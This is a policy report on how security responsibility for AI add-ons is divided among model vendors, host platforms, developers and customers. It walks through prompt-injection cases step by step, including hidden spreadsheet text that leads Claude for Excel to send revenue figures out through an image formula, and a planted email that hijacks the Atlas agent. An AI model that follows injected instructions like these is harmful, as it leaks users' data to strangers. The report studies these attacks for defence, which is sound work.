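# Dividing Security Responsibility for AI Add-ons between Model Vendors and Host Platforms

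## What an AI add-on is and who is involved

An add-on is software that runs inside another company's product, such as an add-in in Excel, an extension in Chrome or a connected app in Google Workspace. An AI add-on passes content from that product to an AI model and may act on what the model returns. Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Google Sheets both work this way, from a chat panel beside the spreadsheet. Several companies build and run the parts of an AI add-on, and it is often unclear which of them must act when the add-on leaks data or an outsider takes control of it.

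Suppose an analyst copies a table of industry growth rates from a website into a company's financial model and asks the AI assistant in the spreadsheet's side panel to compare the two. The table contains hidden instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them and writes a formula that sends the company's revenue figures to a stranger's server. Four parties could each have prevented the leak, and each can blame the others: the spreadsheet's maker, which let the formula run; the company that trained the AI model, which obeyed the hidden text; the company that wrote the side panel, which let the edit through; and the analyst's employer, which had approved the add-on.

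The scene resembles a real leak from Claude for Excel, which PromptArmor's *CellShock* documents. The security firm's guide to the field, *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, traces the pattern across products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and the finance company Ramp. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI suppliers and so benefits if the problem looks large, but it bases the guide on attacks it carried out on working products.

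### The four parties

The host platform is the product the add-on runs in, and the company behind it. It decides what add-ons can technically do, and it usually runs a marketplace where it lists, reviews and removes them. The model vendor trains and serves the AI model. The add-on developer writes and publishes the add-on. The customer is the organisation whose staff use the add-on and whose administrators can allow or block it.

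Sometimes these are four separate organisations. Numerous.ai publishes an add-on for Google Sheets that lets users prompt OpenAI's GPT-4 from a cell. Google is the host platform, OpenAI the model vendor, Numerous the developer, and the user's employer the customer. More often, one company has two roles. Anthropic trains Claude and also develops Claude for Excel, so the other parties are Microsoft and the customer. Ramp makes its own AI spreadsheet, so it had no separate host platform to consult when PromptArmor found a nearly identical leak there. Ramp resolved the flaw on 16 March 2026, the month after disclosure.

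Large customers often reach the model through a cloud provider. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for M365 with third-party platforms*, an organisation can have the Office add-ins send prompts to Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, or through a gateway, which is a relay server the organisation chooses. Anthropic says it has no access to the prompts and outputs in a customer's Amazon or Google account. With Foundry, Microsoft is both the host platform and the cloud provider. "Model vendor" can therefore cover two companies, the one that trained the model and the one that holds the records of its use.

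### The path of one request

Who could have stopped the leak depends on where the data travelled. According to Microsoft's *Office Add-ins platform overview*, an Office add-in consists of a package and a web application that the developer hosts elsewhere. The package contains a manifest, a file that declares the add-in's settings and permissions. When the analyst opens the side panel, Excel reads the manifest and loads the panel from an Anthropic server into a sandbox, a closed-off browser frame. Office.js, a Microsoft script library, lets the panel read and change the workbook.

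When the analyst types a question, the panel sends it to Anthropic's model server along with the earlier conversation, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, a list of tools the model may use and a description of the open file. The firm Pluto Security watched this traffic and found that the add-ins differ in how much they send. Its researchers planted five marker phrases in a Word document and asked Claude to multiply 47 by 23. All five phrases went to Anthropic, because Claude for Word attached the document's whole text to every prompt. The Excel add-in at first sent only sheet names and dimensions.

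If the model needs to read cells, it returns a tool call, which is a structured request for the add-in to do something. The add-in reads the cells and sends their contents to the model. For information from outside the workbook, the model calls a connector, a link through which it reads from or acts in another service. Anthropic's *Connectors and Skills* lists S&P Global, LSEG and Daloopa as common sources of financial data. The call goes from the model to a second Anthropic server, a proxy, which passes it to the connector's operator. The result returns by the same route, and the model uses it in its answer.

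The answer may include an edit to the workbook. Anthropic has the add-in show a confirmation pop-up for a list of riskier spreadsheet functions, including those that fetch outside data or run commands. If the analyst accepts, the add-in writes the formula and Microsoft's Excel calculates it. Some functions contact outside servers by design, and in the analyst's case Excel sends the figures out when it calculates the formula, after the model has finished.

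When a customer routes prompts through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, the prompts no longer go to Anthropic's own model server. Some Foundry deployments keep prompts within Microsoft's Azure cloud, while others run on Anthropic's infrastructure. On all three platforms, Anthropic still serves the side panel, but the panel calls connectors directly from the user's computer instead of through the proxy. A company that could inspect or block a connector call in one arrangement may therefore be unable to see it in the other.

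### Prompt injection

The hidden text in the analyst's table is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a document, page or message that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrated this with recruitment software in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The software sends a model a prompt containing both the instruction to score a CV against the job's requirements and the CV itself. A candidate with no access to the software can still instruct the model to approve the CV by hiding that instruction in its text.

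Database software once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into ordinary web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the document as one run of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers can put tags around the document, train the model to rank some instructions above others, or scan for suspicious text. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes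 tags and role labels as useful engineering but not a "hard security boundary".

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space, unless its architecture enforces a separation. A different architecture might avoid this limit, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists the separation as an open research problem and calls most current methods best-effort. The theorem rules out only perfect prevention, so a model that fell for one attack in a million would be consistent with it.

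OpenAI reached a similar position through its work on Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, describes how the company trained a second model to attack the agent. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and shipped the update. In the same post, it wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected faster discovery and repair to reduce the risk. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was less hopeful. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*,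 that such testing catches obvious failures but does not change "the underlying dynamic".

The two sides disagree less about what to do next. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker. Some callers will deceive the worker, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can grant. David C also wants fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do. Setting those limits is often up to the host platform, the developer or the customer. A vendor can still train a model to fall for fewer attacks, so this argument gives others some responsibility without removing the vendor's.

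It is doubtful that customers can fully meet their own share of the responsibility. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* tells users to open only trusted spreadsheets with the add-in, but people use spreadsheets largely to bring in data from elsewhere. The analyst's workbook was trusted until the analyst pasted data into it.

### Tokens, scopes and permissions

A hijacked assistant can do only what its add-on can do, which depends partly on the add-on's credentials. An OAuth token is a credential that lets an add-on use someone's account without the password, until the token expires or someone revokes it. The account provider issues the token after the user, or an administrator acting for the whole organisation, approves access on a consent screen. The token's scope is the part of the account that the add-on can use.

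Claude for Outlook requests four Microsoft permissions. `Mail.ReadWrite` lets it read and change mail, `Calendars.Read` lets it read the calendar, `User.Read` lets it read the user's basic profile, and `offline_access` lets it renew its access without a new sign-in. Sending mail requires a separate permission that the add-on does not request, so a hijacked assistant could use the add-on's access token to read or delete messages but not to send them. According to Anthropic, the token stays in the user's copy of Outlook and never reaches Anthropic's servers.

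Permission to access an open file is separate from a token for an online account. Microsoft defines five levels of file permission that a developer can declare in the manifest of an Excel, Word or PowerPoint add-in, and Office blocks anything the declared level doesn't allow. Microsoft's *Privacy and security for Office Add-ins* advises developers to request the minimum permission their add-in needs, but an assistant that reads and edits whole workbooks needs broad permission.

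A browser extension declares which browser functions it wants and on which websites it may run, and Chrome warns the user before installing one with broad access. An extension with access to every site can read and change whatever page is open, including webmail. It needs no token for this because the user has already signed in. AI extensions may add their own approval settings. In the Claude in Chrome side panel, Anthropic sets the default to "Automatically approve", which means Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. Users can switch to approving each action by hand. The default is convenient, but it relies on the model's judgement, which prompt injections are designed to corrupt.

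All these controls determine what an add-on can access, but not what prompts it to do so. A mail server receives the same valid token and the same request to open a message whether the request originated with the user or with a line of hidden text.

### Three kinds of trouble

From the customer's side most incidents look alike, in that data has gone somewhere it should not have. The cause determines who can help.

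The developer of a malicious add-on will not repair it or warn anyone, because it does what the developer intended. Stopping it is left to the host platform, which can refuse or remove it, and the customer, who can block it. Microsoft requires developers who publish in its marketplace to prove their identity, sign a contract and supply a privacy policy. These checks make a dishonest developer easier to trace, but they do not test what the software does.

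The developer of an honest but flawed add-on wants it to work safely but has made a mistake or built on a model that outsiders can manipulate. The analyst's leak and the ChatGPT for Google Sheets flaw that PromptArmor reported to OpenAI in May 2026 are both examples. The attacker is an outsider who may never have dealt with any of the four parties. Responsibility is hardest to assign in these cases because a change to any one of the model, the side panel, the spreadsheet or the customer's settings might have prevented the attack.

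In the remaining case, an intruder breaks into an honest developer's systems and exploits customers' trust in that developer. Because an Office add-in loads its program from the developer's server, someone who controlled the server could alter the program for every user at once without changing the package in the marketplace. Software from suppliers further down the chain poses a related risk. Anthropic warns its Office customers that two releases of LiteLLM, a gateway some of them use between the add-in and the model, contained malware that stole credentials. LiteLLM is a legitimate product, and neither the add-in nor the model was at fault. Customers had chosen the gateway themselves, and Anthropic states that it does not audit LiteLLM.

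### The three duties

Whatever the cause, someone has to notice the problem, fix it and tell the people it affects. In this report, a "duty" is a task that someone must do to keep users safe, whether or not law or contract requires a particular company to do it.

Detection means finding out that an add-on is leaking data or acting on a stranger's instructions. It requires records and someone who reads them. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs, and watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. Customers can collect some of these records themselves. Anthropic's *Security, admin auditability, and analytics* describes a setting that sends prompts, responses and tool activity from the Office add-ins to a server the customer runs. A party has met this duty when it recognises the problem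 soon enough to limit the harm and alerts whoever can stop it.

Fixing a flaw means stopping the harm under way and then closing the route that allowed it. An administrator can stop the harm within the customer's own organisation, for instance with the setting that makes Claude's Office add-ins refuse to run, but the flaw remains for everyone else. No vendor can yet make a model immune to prompt injection, so a workable standard for a lasting repair is that the attack no longer achieves its result, even when its wording changes. Issuing a patch does not by itself meet that standard. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that, after two fixes, hidden text in a Word file could still make Microsoft's own assistant alter documents and copy the text into new ones. Microsoft made both the host platform and the assistant,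 so divided responsibility cannot explain the failure.

Disclosure means telling people what they need to know about a flaw, when they need to know it. The company that can repair the flaw needs the technical details immediately and in private. Customers need to know what data leaked and what they should do now. Authorities may be entitled to formal notice, and other defenders benefit from a public account, which often includes a CVE (a public identifier for a single vulnerability). Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports privately and publishes after an agreed time or a fix, is meant to meet these different needs. Håkon Måløy, who found the Word flaw, describes the process in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). He gave Microsoft the steps to reproduce the attack and 90 days' notice, then extended the period twice, to 144 days. The delay gave Microsoft more time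 to work on a repair, but Copilot's users were exposed throughout to a flaw they had not heard of.

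## Working out who controls each part

Before anyone assigns duties for an AI add-on, it helps to list its parts and find out who controls each one. A company can hardly notice or repair a fault in something it can neither see nor change.

Cloud computing companies met a similar problem when customers began running their systems on rented machines, and they adopted the shared-responsibility model to solve it. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer secures its data, user accounts and settings. Amazon calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud.

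Whoever controls a layer is responsible for securing it, so the division of responsibility depends on the product. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to patch the operating system itself. A customer that buys finished software, such as webmail, leaves patching to the provider and looks after little more than its data and its list of users. The customer answers for a leak if it left a storage folder open to the public, while the provider answers for one if a flaw in its software let one customer read another's files.

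### Listing the parts

A reviewer can try the same rule on an AI add-on, which has more layers than a rented server and more companies controlling them. To find the layers, the reviewer follows one request from the user's question to its last effect and lists every part that reads, changes or passes on data.

Vendors' technical pages can help show who controls each part. Anthropic lists the internet domains that its Office add-ins contact and the purpose of each, so that customers can let the traffic through their firewalls. The list also serves as an inventory of the add-ins' parts. For example, one domain serves the side panel, and another evaluates feature flags, which are remote switches that let a developer turn functions on or off without issuing a new version. Anthropic also invites customers to record the add-in's network traffic on a test machine to check its account of where sign-in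 tokens travel.

For each part, the customer then asks who can see it, who can change it and who can switch it off. Seeing a part means inspecting how it works or what it did. The answers often differ. An administrator can switch off an add-on without being able to read its code, and a user can see an approval dialog without knowing what makes it appear. The table applies the method to Claude for Excel when users sign in with Claude accounts. The system prompt is Anthropic's standing instructions to the model.

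| Part | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
| - | - | - | - |
| Model | Anthropic; others see only its output | Anthropic | Anthropic; administrators, by restricting which models staff may use |
| System prompt | Anthropic; anyone who records the traffic on their own computer | Anthropic; users can add instructions of their own | Anthropic |
| Approval dialog | Users see the dialog; Anthropic sees the rule behind it | Anthropic | Users, by choosing a mode that skips it, unless an administrator blocks that mode |
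| Add-on code | Anthropic; researchers can inspect what the side panel loads | Anthropic, at any time, from its own server | Anthropic; Microsoft, by removing the add-on from its marketplace; administrators |
| Connectors | The connector's operator; Anthropic, whose proxy relays the calls | The operator | The operator; Anthropic; the customer |
| Host functions, such as Excel's image formula | Microsoft; users see the results | Microsoft | Microsoft; administrators, for some functions |
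| Host warnings | Users, when a warning appears; Microsoft | Microsoft | Users and administrators, by marking files or folders as trusted |
| Administrator settings | Administrators | Administrators, within the choices that Anthropic and Microsoft offer | Anthropic or Microsoft, by withdrawing a setting |

Several parties can switch off most parts of an add-on, but usually only one can change any given part. A customer can therefore stop a data leak in its own organization fairly quickly but still have to wait for someone else to fix the cause.

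The approval dialog is unusual because the users it protects can turn it off. They can choose "Accept all edits" or "Skip all permissions", and the button that leads to the second mode is labelled "Dangerously always allow". An administrator who deploys the add-in with a customised manifest can remove both options. If a user has turned the dialog off and the administrator could have prevented it, the customer bears at least part of the responsibility for a missed warning.

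### The Claude for Excel leak, link by link

PromptArmor ran its CellShock test on 18 November 2025, while Claude for Excel was in private beta. The leak needed five things to go wrong in a row, and different parties controlled them.

The attack began with imported data, as in the analyst's case. The researchers worked in a new workbook, and the statistics they copied into it contained instructions in blue text on a blue background. The customer could have stopped the attack at this step by keeping outside data away from confidential figures. PromptArmor recommends this, and Anthropic's *Claude for Excel*, a help page from late October, had already listed data imports among the sources to avoid. But the user could not see that this table was dangerous. The add-in might have detected the hidden text, since software can check whether text matches its background, though attackers have other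 ways to hide text.

Next, the model followed the hidden text, which presented the attacker's server as a tool for drawing charts. When the researchers asked for a visual comparison, Claude summarised the confidential figures and put them in a web address on that server. Only Anthropic could have made the model more resistant to such instructions. At the time, the add-in ran only on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a customer who distrusted that model could not pick another.

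The side panel asked for permission before editing the workbook. Its request was labeled "Add visualization" and described the action as "set a cell range". It showed neither the formula nor the web address, so the user saw a harmless description of something they had just asked for. Anthropic wrote the dialog and could have shown both. It also knew of the danger, since the October help page warned that formulas could leak data and listed Excel's image function among the risky ones, although under file access rather than fetching outside data.

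Once the user agreed, the add-in wrote the image formula into a cell. Excel contacted the attacker's server to fetch the picture, and the server logged the requested address, which contained revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. The formula worked as Microsoft had designed it. Microsoft could have made Excel hold back outside requests from formulas written by add-ins, and the customer's administrators could have restricted the function. Anthropic could have used ordinary code in the add-in to search the formula for an outside address before writing it. Because formulas are plain text, this check works even if an attack has manipulated the model.

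Excel's own warnings were the last chance. Excel can alert users before a workbook connects to outside services, but PromptArmor found at least five cases in which it stays silent:

- the user made the workbook on their own computer
- someone has marked the file as trusted
- someone has marked its folder as trusted
- the user has already allowed such content for the session
- the user has allowed it permanently

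The test workbook fell under the first case, which is Microsoft's choice. In the other four, a user or an administrator has relaxed the protection. The exemption for local files presumably made sense when the person who created a workbook also wrote or pasted its formulas, but it makes less sense when an assistant influenced by a stranger's text writes them.

Checking the result afterwards would not have helped much, because the figures had already gone out and the fetched picture was a single white pixel. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, treated the blank as an error and replaced the formula with a normal chart, which removed the visible evidence.

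### What Anthropic changed

PromptArmor told Anthropic about the leak and repeated the test on 24 November, after the add-in had entered public beta. By then, Anthropic had introduced a fuller dialog that warned users when an edit could contact an outside server, and had made a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the default.

Both changes reduced the risk without eliminating it. The fuller dialog did not always appear. PromptArmor suspects that a language model decides when to show it, and if so, the safeguard may be vulnerable to the same manipulation it is meant to prevent. The dialog also failed to display certain invisible characters, so a formula could carry data that even a careful reader would not see. PromptArmor judged Opus 4.5 significantly more resistant but gave no success rates for either model. Users could still select Sonnet 4.5, and the attack still worked on that model. The public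 beta also let users upload files and images directly into the chat, which created another route for hidden instructions.

Anthropic had worked on the two parts it most clearly controlled, the model's compliance with instructions and the approval request. PromptArmor reported no change to Excel's image formula or to the cases in which Excel shows no warning. Microsoft controlled both, but the finding had gone to Anthropic.

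Anthropic now applies an organisation's model access settings to the add-in, so the customer's administrator can stop staff from using a weaker model. This helps only if the administrator knows which models are weaker, and the vendor is better placed to know.

### Where the cloud model fails

Applying the cloud rule to this leak gives an unsatisfying answer. Excel fetched an image, as the formula is designed to do. Its warnings stayed off for a local file, as Microsoft intended. The add-in asked for permission before editing, and the user agreed. Only the model plainly misbehaved, and nobody could have guaranteed its behaviour.

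Shared responsibility works in the cloud because the party in charge of a layer can usually put it into a known state, for example by making a storage folder private or patching a server. In the test, Claude's output depended on Anthropic's training, the user's question and a table that a stranger had written. Anthropic controlled the training, but training could only make a bad result less likely.

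Cloud providers accept responsibility for their layers even though ordinary software also contains flaws its maker does not know about, which is a fair objection to treating AI as a special case. However, a programmer can correct a faulty line of code and test that the fault has gone, whereas a retrained model may still be misled by a different wording. It is therefore reasonable to hold Anthropic responsible for how it trains and tests its models, which ones it offers and how quickly it withdraws weak ones. It would be much harder to hold it to a promise that no document will ever mislead Claude.

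The cloud model has a second weakness here, at the points where one company's part meets another's. Excel's exemption for local files relied on an assumption about where formulas come from, and the add-in undermined that assumption even though Microsoft had not changed Excel. Each company could have reviewed its own parts and found nothing broken. A list of parts is therefore incomplete unless it also includes each part's assumptions about the others, such as that a person will read a dialog or that a local workbook contains nothing a stranger wrote.

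Someone then has to be responsible for each assumption. The developer is the obvious candidate because it introduces the new behaviour and chooses what its add-on may write, but Anthropic cannot change Excel's exemptions and may not know them all. In a workable split, the host platform would document when its protections do not trigger, and the developer would design for those cases.

The customer's share of responsibility is also harder to carry out than in the cloud, where an administrator can check whether a storage folder is public. An analyst using an AI add-on cannot check a table for instructions that a model can read but people cannot see.

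The rule still holds for everything around the model. If the companies treat the model's output as untrusted, whoever controls the part that receives it can be responsible for what that output can do. In the Excel case, Anthropic would be responsible for writing a formula without showing the server address it contains, Microsoft for letting the formula contact that server without warning, and the customer for any protection it had switched off. Nobody would have to guarantee the model's behaviour, and each company would be responsible for something it can fix.

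### Three routes to the same spreadsheet

If gaps between companies cause part of the trouble, having one company control more of the parts should help. Claude can access an Excel workbook by three routes, and each divides control of the parts differently.

For the vendor's own add-in, on the route shown in the table, the user signs in with a Claude account. Anthropic supplies the side panel, the system prompt and the model, and handles the data under its own terms. It deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, and does not apply the organisation's custom retention period. Its Enterprise audit logs do not include the add-in's activity. Microsoft is responsible for Excel and the marketplace. The customer decides who gets the add-in, although individuals can install it themselves if the administrator allows them access to the Office Store.

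Anthropic began letting customers run the same add-in through their cloud provider on 11 March 2026, according to VentureBeat. The customer's cloud account supplies the model, and the customer takes on more of the work. Its staff manage the credentials, decide which connectors exist and choose which models to enable. Anthropic's instructions for Amazon and Google still allow Sonnet 4.5, the model that PromptArmor manipulated, so a customer can unintentionally keep using an older model.

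The side panel and Excel stay the same, so this route would have left most of the CellShock chain unchanged. It mainly changes who holds the data and the records. The exception is a customer that runs its own gateway, which can inspect or block the model's replies as they pass through the gateway to the side panel.

Responsibility for the data depends on which cloud the customer uses. With Amazon and Google, the platform's terms govern what Anthropic collects, and Anthropic receives metadata such as token counts and tool use. With Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic runs the models as an "independent processor", meaning it handles the data under its own terms. Anthropic receives content that its safety systems flag even when the deployment runs on Azure.

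This has been hard for customers to follow. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Microsoft 365 with third-party platforms* grouped Microsoft with Amazon and Google and said that Anthropic had no access to prompts or outputs in any of the three. By November, Anthropic had given Foundry the separate description above. A customer that approved the add-in in the spring would have had to reread the page to notice the change. In April, Meyer (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Clarification Need*, what Anthropic retains from Foundry customers and whose policy decides it.

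The choice of model also affects who holds a customer's data. Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview* quotes Anthropic's rule for its Mythos-class models, its most capable group, which includes Claude Fable 5. Under this rule, Anthropic retains prompts and outputs for 30 days for safety purposes "on every platform where these models are offered". A customer that picked a cloud provider to keep its prompts away from Anthropic may lose that benefit by selecting one of these newer models.

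Copilot is Microsoft's own assistant, and Microsoft lets business users choose Claude for editing in Excel once it is enabled for their organisation. Microsoft supplies the assistant's interface, the spreadsheet, the warnings and the administrator settings. Anthropic supplies the model as a subprocessor, which means it handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf while the customer's contract remains with Microsoft.

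In 2025, customers used Claude in Copilot under Anthropic's separate commercial terms. Microsoft began replacing that arrangement on 7 January 2026 and ended the older option on 1 May. Microsoft's Product Terms now apply to most Claude models, as does its Data Protection Addendum, the contract that governs how it handles personal data. Anthropic may use the data only to provide the service. Microsoft assesses its subprocessors before taking them on, monitors them afterwards and publishes a list of them that customers can track for changes. Customers can therefore take complaints about how Claude handled their data in Copilot to Microsoft.

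The exception is again the models that require Anthropic to retain data. Microsoft classes Anthropic as an independent processor for these models and tells customers on its support page that "the model provider, not Microsoft," controls how the data is stored and processed. Under the current wording, quoted in Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), the Microsoft Customer Agreement does not cover data that Anthropic stores. Microsoft leaves these models off until an administrator enables them. According to Hale's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (2026), Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the retention rule. The rule allows Anthropic to keep flagged content for up to two years. Selecting a different Claude model within Copilot can therefore change which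 company is responsible for the data.

Many European customers are about to get the third route for the ordinary Claude models without asking for it. *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced on 5 November that Microsoft would process Claude requests from European customers within the region by the end of the year. The setting was then off by default there. Nine days later, Topedia Blog reported that Microsoft would turn Claude on from 9 December for every organisation in the region whose administrator had made no choice. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same date for Britain. Microsoft is also withdrawing an option that let administrators allow Claude in Office apps such as Excel but nowhere else in Copilot. Administrators can still refuse Claude altogether or limit it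 to certain staff.

They may also find it hard to see which company handled a request. Since 24 July 2026, Copilot has been able to send work to models that OpenAI runs, as well as to OpenAI models that Microsoft runs. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products, found it unclear how Copilot's model menu would distinguish the two groups of models.

Copilot closes some of the gaps because Microsoft can change the approval step, the image formula and the warnings together, which no company can do on the other two routes. Microsoft cannot retrain Claude, but it can stop offering a model that proves too easy to mislead. Controlling the parts around the model makes a good repair possible but does not guarantee one. For example, the Word flaw survived two of Microsoft's fixes.

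The subprocessor terms also cover less than a customer might assume. They specify who may store prompts and for what purpose. In a leak like CellShock, both companies could comply with those terms while the customer's own copy of Excel sent the figures to a stranger with the user's approval. The data-handling terms do not settle whether Microsoft would be liable to the customer in that case.

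## Reviewing an add-on before and after it is listed

A host platform can review an add-on when the developer submits it to the marketplace, before anyone installs it. Reviewers can reject software that steals data and make honest developers justify the access they request. But they examine only the submitted version, and much of an AI add-on runs on servers that its developer or model vendor can change after the review.

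### From open installation to compulsory review

In Chrome's early years, people could install an extension from any website. Google later made its own store the normal source and now reviews what it lists there. Apple has controlled the distribution of iPhone apps since it opened the App Store in 2008. Apple states in commitments to Britain's competition regulator that it "reviews every app in the App Store".

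Once developers had to distribute extensions through a store, its owner could set conditions. In December 2013, Google began requiring each extension to have one narrow, easily understood purpose, according to The Verge's *New Chrome Web Store rules demand extensions ‘have a single purpose’* (2013). Google mainly wanted to keep Chrome fast and simple, but the rule also helps a reviewer, who can ask why an extension that promises to block adverts needs to read email. Limits on access followed in 2019. Kastrenakes's *Google Chrome extensions will be required to minimize access to user data* reported that extensions would have to use the "minimum set of permissions necessary".

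Google also restricted where an extension's code can come from. Without such a rule, a developer could submit a harmless package that downloads different code after approval. Google's *Program Policies* require extensions built to the current standard, Manifest V3, to carry their logic in the package, so that a reviewer can tell what they do from the submitted code. They may fetch pictures or a settings file from a server, but they may not fetch program code or include an interpreter that runs complex commands sent from outside. Google exempts code that runs in isolation from the extension's special powers, for instance in an iframe, which displays one web page inside another.

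Office add-ins load their code from the developer's server, so Anthropic can fix Claude for Excel for every user at once. But this also means Microsoft's reviewers cannot be sure that customers are running the version they reviewed.

### What the stores check now

Google runs automated checks on every new extension and every new version. People also review some of them, especially those that request sensitive permissions, according to Google's *Check on your review status*. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* adds that new developers and significant code changes can get closer scrutiny. Google also re-examines published extensions from time to time and when users report odd behaviour. Depending on what it finds, it warns the developer, removes the extension from the store or disables it on users' devices. Developers can publish certain safe changes to network-filtering rules without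 review, according to Google's *Skip review for eligible changes*.

Under Chrome's general rules, an extension may not send messages on a user's behalf unless the user can first confirm the content and recipients. If hidden text hijacked an AI email assistant that followed this rule, the user would still have a chance to stop the message.

Google announced further policy changes on 1 July 2026, with enforcement to begin on 1 August (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Google now bans extensions designed to get around the "safety guardrails, usage restrictions, or other protective measures" of AI services. This protects AI services from their users, but it does not protect a user whose assistant follows instructions in a stranger's text. The changes to the data rules are more useful to customers. An extension may collect only data strictly necessary for its stated purpose, and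 its developer must prominently disclose all collection and tell users if data handling changes after installation.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) hold developers responsible even for parts of an app that other companies supply, including advertising networks and third-party software kits: "You are responsible for making sure everything in your app complies". Guideline 5.1.2(i), as Cult of Mac quotes it, requires the user's explicit permission for an app to share personal data with outsiders, "including with third-party AI". Apple does reject apps on this ground. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer quotes a rejection message in which Apple asks for an explanation of what data the app sends to an AI service, and tells the developer to name the recipient and obtain permission. The developer had already revised the app and kept receiving the same answer.

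OpenAI is also a host platform when other companies' software runs inside ChatGPT. Its plugin directory lists packages that can contain skills, which are reusable instructions for the model, and connections to a developer's server. These connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to use outside tools. OpenAI reviews each package before its first publication. After that, it picks up changes to the server automatically, and "eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks". A developer must submit a new package to change the skills or the listing details.

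The developer also has to accept OpenAI's rules. The guidelines in OpenAI's developer documentation, *Apps SDK*, apply to every builder. In announcing that submissions were open, OpenAI told developers to include the required connection details and testing guidelines. According to an earlier help page, written while the rules were still a draft, OpenAI expects an app to comply with its usage policies, be suitable for all audiences and have a clear privacy policy.

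The table compares these policies with Microsoft's for Office add-ins. Google runs a separate marketplace for Workspace add-ons, where requests for sensitive scopes can trigger further assessment.

| Marketplace | What the store checks | Whether it checks updates | What the developer must promise |
| - | - | - | - |
| Chrome Web Store, run by Google | Code, permissions and listing, always with automated tools and sometimes by hand | Yes, apart from certain filtering rules; Google also re-reviews published extensions | To request "the narrowest permissions necessary", collect only data the stated purpose requires and disclose later changes in data handling |
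| App Store, run by Apple | Every app against Apple's guidelines, including its disclosures about third-party AI | Yes, when the developer submits a new version | To answer for third-party code and get permission before sharing personal data with third-party AI |
| Microsoft's marketplace, for Office add-ins | The developer's identity and privacy policy, among other requirements | The developer can change the program on its own server without changing the listed package | To follow the contract it signs with Microsoft and supply a privacy policy |
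| ChatGPT plugin directory, run by OpenAI | The package, with automated checks followed by a review | New packages for changed skills or listing details; automated checks for eligible server changes | To follow OpenAI's usage policies, suit all audiences and supply a privacy policy |

Most of these promises concern what an add-on collects and who receives it. A developer could keep all of them and still publish an assistant that hidden text can mislead. In the Claude for Excel leak, revenue figures went to the attacker's server even though the developer had no wish to collect them.

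Checking every update also delays repairs, which wait in the same queue as everything else. On 23 April 2026, Benz (2026) apologised in *PSA* on behalf of the Chrome Web Store team for delays that followed a surge in new extensions. The developer of an extension with 600,000 users replied that a fix for a serious fault had been in review for seven days. Others reported waits of more than three weeks. Several developers asked Google to give priority to established extensions, and some offered to pay for it.

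Their frustration is understandable, but faster review for established publishers would be risky, because one bad update to an extension with millions of users can do far more harm than a new extension with none. Google says it puts every submission through the same review system regardless of the developer's record, although Benz later wrote that the team had begun prioritising the queue differently. Bay (2026) reported in *Chrome Web Store updates* that review times had returned to expected levels by August. By then, Google had also set a default limit of two extensions per publisher, which it can raise on request.

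### A government's division of the duties

Each store owner writes its own rules, but the British government has tried to set a common minimum and to say which party should meet each part of it. It published a voluntary code in December 2022 and revised it in October 2023. The latest version, *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023), assigns eight principles to three parties: the store operator, the app developer and the "platform developer", which makes the operating system and the interface that apps use. For an Excel add-in, Microsoft is both the operator and the platform developer.

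Under the code, the operator vets new apps and updates for security and publishes an outline of its checks. It makes an app unavailable within 48 hours of verifying that the app is clearly malicious, and should then look at other apps from the same account. The developer should request only the permissions its app needs, keep the main function working when a user refuses optional ones, and monitor the outside code it relies on for known flaws. Because the operator sets the store's rules, it should also take "reasonable steps" to verify that the other two parties follow the code.

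This is close to the division of responsibility that an AI add-on needs, but it leaves out the model vendor. The code does not require business-to-business API providers, companies whose services other software calls over the internet, to comply. A company that only supplies a model to someone else's add-on appears to be one of these providers. The government's reason for exempting them is that developers are responsible for understanding the services they use.

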